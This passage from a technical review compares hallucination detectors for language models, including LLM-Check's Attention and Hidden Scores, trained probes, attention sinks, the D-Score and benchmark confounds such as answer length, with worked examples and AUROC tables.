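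The range doesn't hold everywhere. Early layers worked best on the SelfCheckGPT sentences, and layer 5 was best for unverifiable claims. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found similar variation when they trained classifiers on hidden states. The best layer was always somewhere in the middle of the model, but which one varied considerably between datasets and models. They propose a way to choose a layer without labels, based on how many dimensions it takes to describe the hidden states of a set of responses. This number rises and falls from layer to layer, and they pick the first lasting peak. They designed the rule for trained classifiers, so it may not find the right layer for the Attention Score.

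In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) tested how well the Attention Score works when its layer was chosen on a different kind of text. They computed the score over response tokens only, with the open model Qwen3-8B, on answers from six sources that included financial filings and medical research. For each source, they picked the best layer using about 150 labelled answers. AUROC averaged about 62% on new answers from the same source and 57% on answers from the other five. It is therefore better to choose the layer using labelled examples from the application where the score will be used.

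### Sampling error and false alarms

Sriramanan and colleagues give no error bars, explaining that the scores are deterministic, so running them again on the same data gives the same values. A different set of responses would still give a different result. By a standard formula, the 95% margin for the Attention Score on FAVA-Annotation is about 5 points either way, or roughly 67% to 78%. The Attention Score's lead over INSIDE is too large to be sampling error alone, but the difference between INSIDE and the Hidden Score could be. The margin is about 15 points for the smaller groups, which are the 50 responses in the test of wrong relations and the 54 GPT-4 summaries.

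Even if the main result is exactly right, the detector would miss most hallucinations at a strict threshold. In a set of 1,000 responses, 100 of them hallucinated, the Attention Score at a 5% false positive rate would catch about 15 hallucinations and wrongly flag 45 truthful responses, so only one flag in four would be correct. Sriramanan and colleagues acknowledge that detection at low false positive rates needs to improve. They suggest using LLM-Check as a first screen, with a search for evidence whenever it flags a response. False alarms would do less harm in that role, so the threshold could be looser, but any hallucination the screen missed would never be checked.

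### Speed

Sriramanan and colleagues timed the methods on FAVA-Annotation with Llama 2 7B and one Nvidia A5000 graphics card. They report the average time per response, and the times for SelfCheckGPT and INSIDE include generating the extra answers.

| Method | Seconds per response | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether the response is true | 0.17 | 50.30% |
| Attention Score | 0.22 | 72.34% |
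| Logit entropy | 0.23 | 53.80% |
| Hidden Score | 2.72 | 58.44% |
| FAVA model | 9.71 | 53.29% |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt variant | 75.87 | 50.08% |
| INSIDE | 97.64 | 59.03% |

The claimed speedups of up to 45 times over the FAVA model and 450 times over INSIDE are based on the Attention Score, which was 44 and 444 times faster. Logit entropy was close, at 42 and 425 times faster, but the Hidden Score was only 3.6 and 36 times faster. Simply asking the model was faster than computing any of LLM-Check's scores, though with Llama 2 7B the answers were no better than guessing.

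The times for the Hidden and Attention Scores cover all 32 layers, but a detector in use needs only one. Using one layer would save little time for the Attention Score, because most of its time probably goes into running the model. It would save more for the Hidden Score, which needs a slow matrix decomposition at every layer. If running the model takes about 0.2 seconds, each decomposition takes about 0.08 seconds, and a single-layer Hidden Score would take roughly 0.3 seconds.

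### Memory

The Attention Score needs little arithmetic, but the usual way of computing it takes a lot of memory. Attention maps are square, so doubling the length of a text quadruples their size. Volodichev and colleagues estimate that the maps of one layer with 32 heads take up about a gigabyte for 4,000 tokens. Storing the maps of every layer of Qwen3-8B for a text of 8,400 tokens would take 152 gigabytes, more than their 94-gigabyte graphics card could hold.

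The score uses only the diagonal of each attention map, so nearly all the memory spent on storing full maps is wasted. For 4,096 tokens and 32 heads, the full maps contain about 537 million numbers and the diagonals about 131,000. Most current software avoids storing the maps by using FlashAttention, which works through each map in small tiles and discards each tile after use. A detector that needs complete maps loses this saving.

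Volodichev and colleagues recover the diagonal without the maps. Before a head assigns weights, it computes a raw score sᵢⱼ for how well token i matches each token j that it can attend to. It then turns the scores into weights by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. The logarithm of a token's weight on itself is therefore

log Kᵢᵢ = sᵢᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)

For example, if a token's raw scores are 2 and 1 for two earlier tokens and 0 for itself, the sum of the exponentials is about 11.1, and its logarithm is 2.41. The token's log-weight on itself is therefore −2.41, a weight of about 9%. FlashAttention already saves the logarithm of the sum for every token, so the detector only needs to recompute one raw score per token and head.

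They built this into a program that also collects the attention statistics of four other detectors. Collecting all the statistics from every head and layer of Qwen3-8B made a pass through the model take 16% longer for texts of 2,000 tokens and 1.4% longer for 35,000 tokens. The stored statistics took 22.5 kilobytes per response token. In one example with 7,200 tokens, the program added 53 milliseconds and 23 megabytes, while computing full attention maps one layer at a time added 501 milliseconds and 2.1 gigabytes. LLM-Check's diagonal is among the less demanding statistics, so collecting it alone should take less time and memory than these totals.

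The savings matter mainly for long texts. The program has a fixed overhead of about 60 milliseconds for Qwen3-8B, and on inputs of 90 to 253 tokens it raised the time per pass from 33 to 108 milliseconds. It also averages the log-weights over the response only, so that a long prompt doesn't dilute the average. Volodichev and colleagues have not compared how well this version and the original detect hallucinations.

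## How the scores compare with other internal-state detectors

The Attention Score averages over all the heads in a layer, so any differences between heads are lost. To find out how much this averaging matters, Jakub Binkowski and colleagues compared the score with a trained probe in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*. The probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples. It uses the same log-determinants that make up the Attention Score but receives a separate value for each head, which gives 1,024 values for Llama 3.1 8B (32 heads in each of 32 layers). For the comparison, three open models answered questions from six datasets, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers.

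The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column is for a probe that uses different features of the attention maps.

| Dataset | Attention Score, all layers | Attention Score, best layer | Probe on log-determinants | Probe on Laplacian features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 49.3% | 52.5% | 76.9% | 83.0% |
| HaluEval-QA | 58.9% | 64.2% | 82.7% | 87.4% |
| NQ-Open | 55.6% | 60.7% | 79.3% | 82.7% |
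| SQuAD v2 | 53.8% | 57.2% | 74.8% | 79.1% |
| TriviaQA | 53.2% | 60.2% | 84.2% | 88.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 54.1% | 62.9% | 81.4% | 82.9% |

Choosing the best layer helps only a little. On TriviaQA, it raises the Attention Score from 53.2% to 60.2%, while a probe that reads the heads of one layer separately reaches 75.4% and a probe that reads every head in every layer reaches 84.2%. The best layer for the Attention Score was the first one on three of the six datasets, far from layers 19 to 23, which worked best in LLM-Check's main test.

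Averaging probably loses so much because hallucinations raise the log-determinants of some heads and lower those of others. Suppose a hallucination raises one head's log-determinant by 0.5 and lowers another's by 0.5. The average stays the same, but the output of a probe that gives the two heads weights of +1 and −1 changes by 1. Binkowski and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between hallucinated and correct answers in 80% of the heads on TriviaQA, which fits this explanation, although with thousands of answers even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

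### Laplacian features

The Laplacian features also take account of the attention that tokens receive from other tokens. Binkowski and colleagues treat an attention map as a graph, with tokens as nodes and attention weights as the connections between them. The graph's Laplacian is a matrix that, like the attention map, has only zeros above the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are again its diagonal entries. For token i, the eigenvalue is

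λᵢ = (average weight token i receives from itself and all later tokens) − (weight token i gives itself)

In the earlier three-token map, with rows (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the first token receives weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.6, which average 0.7. Its weight on itself is 1, so its eigenvalue is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. The other two eigenvalues are −0.1 and 0. Swapping the third token's weights on the first two tokens leaves the Attention Score unchanged but changes the eigenvalues to −0.4, 0.05 and 0.

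The probe receives up to 100 of the largest eigenvalues from each head, compressed to 512 numbers. Its average AUROC across the six datasets is 84%, compared with 80% for the probe on log-determinants and 54% for the Attention Score over all layers. Most of the improvement over the Attention Score therefore comes from training on separate heads, not from the new features.

### How much training data a probe needs

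Sriramanan and colleagues had less success with trained classifiers. Two that they trained on hidden states had AUROCs of 55.76% and 56.52%, little better than guessing. The small number of training examples may be one reason.

A probe trained on few examples can still be accurate. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained probes on about 280 examples per dataset, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each probe's input was the hidden state of the answer's last token at one layer. At the best layer, AUROC was between 90.4% and 100% on four datasets. A more complex neural network was hardly more accurate than a linear probe, so the useful information seems to lie along a single direction in the hidden states.

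These results probably overstate how well such a probe would work in practice. The benchmarks, not the models, supplied both the true and false answers, so a probe can do well by detecting how a benchmark's false answers are written. On HaluEval-QA, where Dahlem and colleagues found that hallucinated answers tend to be longer, every probe scored at least 99.7%. The test sets had only about 80 examples each, and the reported layer is the one that did best on them.

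### Attention sinks

*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, a later paper by Binkowski and two colleagues, proposes an explanation for why attention maps help detect hallucinations. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from later tokens even though it carries little meaning. The strongest sink is usually the special marker at the start of the text, but spaces and punctuation marks can also be sinks.

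Attention sinks tend to lower the diagonal of an attention map because each token's weights must add up to one. If a token puts 80% of its attention on a sink, it has at most 20% left for itself, so the log of its weight on itself can't exceed log 0.2, or about −1.61. With 90% on the sink, the limit drops to about −2.30. Stronger sinks therefore tend to lower the Attention Score. But the score also falls when a token spreads its attention over many ordinary words, so a low score doesn't necessarily indicate a sink.

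Their detector, SinkProbe, measures sinks directly. Each token's sink score is the average attention weight it receives from itself and later tokens, which is the Laplacian eigenvalue without the subtraction. A logistic regression then uses the largest sink scores from every head. Accuracy rose most when the number of scores per head increased from two to five. The top-ranked sink is almost always in the prompt, but the lower a sink ranks, the more likely it is to be in the answer.

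SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, including two datasets of mathematics problems. Its lead was under 2% in 21 of those cases, often less than the variation between test splits. On one of the mathematics datasets, the probe on LLM-Check's log-determinants scored 80.9% with Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 75.7% for SinkProbe. The SinkProbe researchers caution that the link between sinks and hallucinations is a correlation, and suggest testing whether changing how sinks form would reduce hallucinations.

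The untrained Attention Score did much better in this paper than in the 2025 one, with AUROC values between 63.7% and 77.3%. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, it rose from 53.2% to 67.8%. The researchers don't explain the improvement. They list three main changes to their method, none of which should much affect an untrained score: an extra dataset, cross-validation and the removal of a compression step from the probes. They also used different prompts and a different judge, GPT-4.1, either of which might matter. Randomness in the generated answers isn't the cause, because they used a low sampling temperature of 0.1, and the 2025 figure at that temperature was only 51.1%.

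### Which direction indicates a hallucination

In LLM-Check's "Big Al" example, the hallucinated text has the higher Attention Score. The SinkProbe paper, however, describes LLM-Check as finding lower scores for hallucinations. SinkProbe's own theory also predicts lower scores if hallucinations come with stronger sinks. Its results don't establish which direction is right, because the researchers may have reversed the sign of the scores before computing AUROC. They label hallucinations as 1 and say they measured AUROC directly on the raw scores, which, taken literally, means that hallucinations scored higher in all 28 tests.

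The direction of the relationship between the score and hallucination may really vary. In the 2025 experiments, the Attention Score over all layers had an AUROC of 57.8% on NQ-Open and 45.8% on SQuAD v2 for the same model, Phi-3.5, at the same temperature. An AUROC below 50% means the relationship is reversed, though only slightly in this case. Response length also affects the score and could reverse the relationship, since hallucinated answers are longer in some datasets and shorter in others.

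An unstable direction is a serious problem for a detector without labels. Suppose high scores indicate hallucination with an AUROC of 70% on one kind of text. If the direction reverses on another kind, the AUROC there is 30%, so the detector would flag truthful responses more often than hallucinated ones. Without labels, its users would have no way to notice the reversal.

If the signal is strong, a few labeled responses can show whether higher or lower scores indicate hallucination. By a standard approximation, 20 hallucinated and 20 truthful responses identify the right direction about 99% of the time when the true AUROC is 70%, but only about 70% of the time when it is 55%. A probe learns the direction for each head during training, so the direction is in doubt only when the text differs from its training data.

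### Counting directions in the hidden states

The Hidden Score adds up the logarithms of all the singular values of the hidden states, so one large value can make up for several small ones. In *D-Score*, published in July 2026, Bianca Raimondi and colleagues at the University of Bologna count large singular values instead. The D-Score is the number of singular values for which

σ₁/σᵢ ≤ τ

where σ₁ is the largest singular value and τ is a chosen tolerance. Suppose one two-token text has singular values of 4 and 1, and another has 2 and 2. The product is 4 in both cases, so both have a Hidden Score of log 4, or about 1.39. With a tolerance of 3, the first text has a D-Score of 1, because 4/1 is more than 3. The second has a D-Score of 2.

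The idea is that a well-supported text keeps the hidden states close to a few main directions, while a false claim adds others, such as traces of the correct information. Raimondi and colleagues prove that if a conflict adds q strong directions at right angles to the existing ones, the D-Score rises by at least q. They do not prove that hallucinations produce such a conflict, and they acknowledge that long or complex texts could also raise the score.

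They tested the D-Score on two of LLM-Check's datasets. The table shows AUROC, with the Attention Score figures taken from LLM-Check.

| Scoring model | D-Score, FAVA-Annotation | Hidden Score, FAVA-Annotation | Attention Score, FAVA-Annotation | D-Score, RAGTruth | Hidden Score, RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62.87% | 58.44% | 72.34% | 57.30% | 54.11% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.98% | 57.10% | 68.19% | 61.53% | 54.95% |
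| Vicuna 7B | 63.93% | 58.22% | 71.69% | 60.20% | 51.93% |

The D-Score has a higher AUROC than the Hidden Score throughout, but Raimondi and colleagues leave out the Attention Score, which has a higher AUROC on FAVA-Annotation for all three models. Their results use the best layer for each model, as LLM-Check's do, and the D-Score also requires choosing a tolerance. They found that similar settings gave similar results for Llama 3, so its AUROC doesn't depend on one lucky combination. With Llama 3 on RAGTruth, the D-Score caught fewer hallucinations than the Hidden Score at a 5% false alarm rate (12.86% against 15.77%), although Raimondi and colleagues write that it improves every metric.

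### Errors the model can and can't recognize

Raimondi and colleagues distinguish errors that a model internally represents as unlikely from errors that it lacks the information to recognize. They intend the D-Score only for the first kind. The Hidden Score and Attention Score have the same limitation when they rely on a conflict between a statement and the information available to the model. These two scores may detect uncertainty instead, but a model can also be uncertain about a true statement.

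To test the distinction, the researchers asked each model whether the responses contained hallucinations, then removed the hallucinated responses that the model failed to identify. The D-Score's AUROC rose from 66.98% to 72.51% for Llama 3 and from 63.93% to 65.46% for Vicuna, but didn't improve for Llama 2. The Llama 3 result is hard to interpret because it covers only 118 responses, when keeping all the truthful ones should have left at least 167. The researchers don't explain the difference.

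### Answer length and unreliable labels

A detector can appear to work because its score tracks the length of an answer. *The Illusion of Progress* compares several detectors with a baseline that counts the tokens in each answer. The detectors include perplexity, the score from INSIDE, and the Hidden Score (which the paper calls LogDet), but not the Attention Score. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered questions from three datasets, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers.

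| Average AUROC | Llama, no examples in prompt | Mistral, no examples in prompt | Llama, five examples | Mistral, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Score | 52.0% | 54.4% | 64.8% | 64.1% |
| Answer length | 64.3% | 64.4% | 67.1% | 69.3% |
| Perplexity | 72.5% | 57.0% | 78.4% | 63.5% |

Length alone beat the Hidden Score in all four settings. Perplexity beat length for Llama but not for Mistral. If the judge labeled an answer a refusal, this test counted it as a hallucination, so a detector also got credit for flagging answers in which the model declined to guess. Binkowski and colleagues excluded refusals, which makes the two sets of results harder to compare.

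The way researchers label answers can make the effect of answer length look like skill at detecting hallucinations. Many earlier studies used ROUGE-L, which measures how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer in the same order. In an example from *The Illusion of Progress*, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". A model gave the correct year in a 12-word sentence that also named the author. Only the year matches the reference, so the ROUGE-L score is about 0.15. That is below the usual cutoff of 0.3, so the correct answer counts as a hallucination.

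Any detector that tracks answer length scores better with such labels. For Mistral's answers to TriviaQA without examples in the prompt, switching from ROUGE labels to the language-model judge lowered the Hidden Score's AUROC from 84.3% to 60.6% and answer length's from 92.9% to 67.3%. When human annotators checked 200 answers on which the two labelling methods often disagreed, they agreed much more closely with the language-model judge. LLM-Check's tests on FAVA-Annotation and RAGTruth avoid this labelling problem because they use human annotations, but length could still influence the scores.

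### Results across 17 datasets

The broadest comparison, *OpenHalDet*, tests 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four main models. LLM-Check is not one of the 16, but perplexity, INSIDE, and Azaria and Mitchell's classifier are. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on some of the tasks.

| Task | Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | Perplexity | INSIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 81.03% | 75.99% | 62.02% |
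| Answers based on retrieved documents | 77.98% | 70.76% | 56.45% |
| Summarization | 66.60% | 64.35% | 50.76% |
| Mathematics | 83.32% | 78.34% | 72.14% |
| Writing code | 71.24% | 63.78% | 72.14% |
| Using software tools | 93.15% | 83.24% | 62.19% |
| Multilingual questions | 68.22% | 69.21% | 53.00% |

Access to a model's internal states doesn't guarantee better detection. With Llama 3.2 3B, detectors that read internal states averaged 65.91% across all tasks, slightly less than those that used only output probabilities (66.47%) or text (66.07%). Scores varied widely among the internal-state detectors, with the best reaching 75.45% and another scoring 56.67%. Methods that generate extra answers require much more computation and weren't consistently more accurate.

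The benchmark favours some detectors in two ways. The trained detectors were trained on 60% of each dataset and tested on another part of the same dataset, so the table doesn't show how well they would work on unfamiliar text. Also, none of the more than 500 AUROC values that *OpenHalDet* reports by task is below 50%, though many are close to it. Weak detectors should score slightly below 50% about as often as slightly above. One explanation is that the researchers reversed a detector's scores whenever its AUROC was below 50%, which a user without labels couldn't do.

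### The case for scores without training

LLM-Check's scores don't use a training set, so they avoid the work of labelling one and can't overfit to it. Trained probes can overfit substantially. In one of the 2025 experiments on TruthfulQA, which has only 817 questions, a probe on the eigenvalues of the attention maps reached 97.9% on its training data and 81.9% on new answers. A probe on attention features also can't be reused on a model with a different number of heads or layers, whereas LLM-Check's formula works on any open model.

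An untrained score can also be accurate in some settings. Aiersilan measured how widely the last token of an answer spreads its attention. On HaluEval-QA, where the prompt contains a passage with the relevant evidence, this measure had an AUROC of 86.6% to 94.1% at the first layer. On the other three datasets, it ranged from 48.9% to 77.4%, even at the best of three layers.

Probes were usually more accurate than the Attention Score even on datasets they weren't trained on, where the score should compare best because a probe's training may not apply. Binkowski and colleagues trained probes on each of their six datasets and tested them on the other five. Average AUROC for the probe on log-determinants fell from about 80% on the dataset it was trained on to about 67% on the others, and the Laplacian probe fell from 84% to 71%. The Attention Score averaged about 60% at its best layer on each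 dataset.

Probes transferred better between some datasets than others. The log-determinant probe trained on TriviaQA matched one trained on NQ-Open when both were tested on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions (both about 79%). On TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit common misconceptions, the TriviaQA probe scored 57.2%, below the Attention Score's 62.9% at its best layer. All six datasets use questions with short answers, so these experiments don't show whether a probe trained on them would work on the long chatbot responses where the Attention Score did best.
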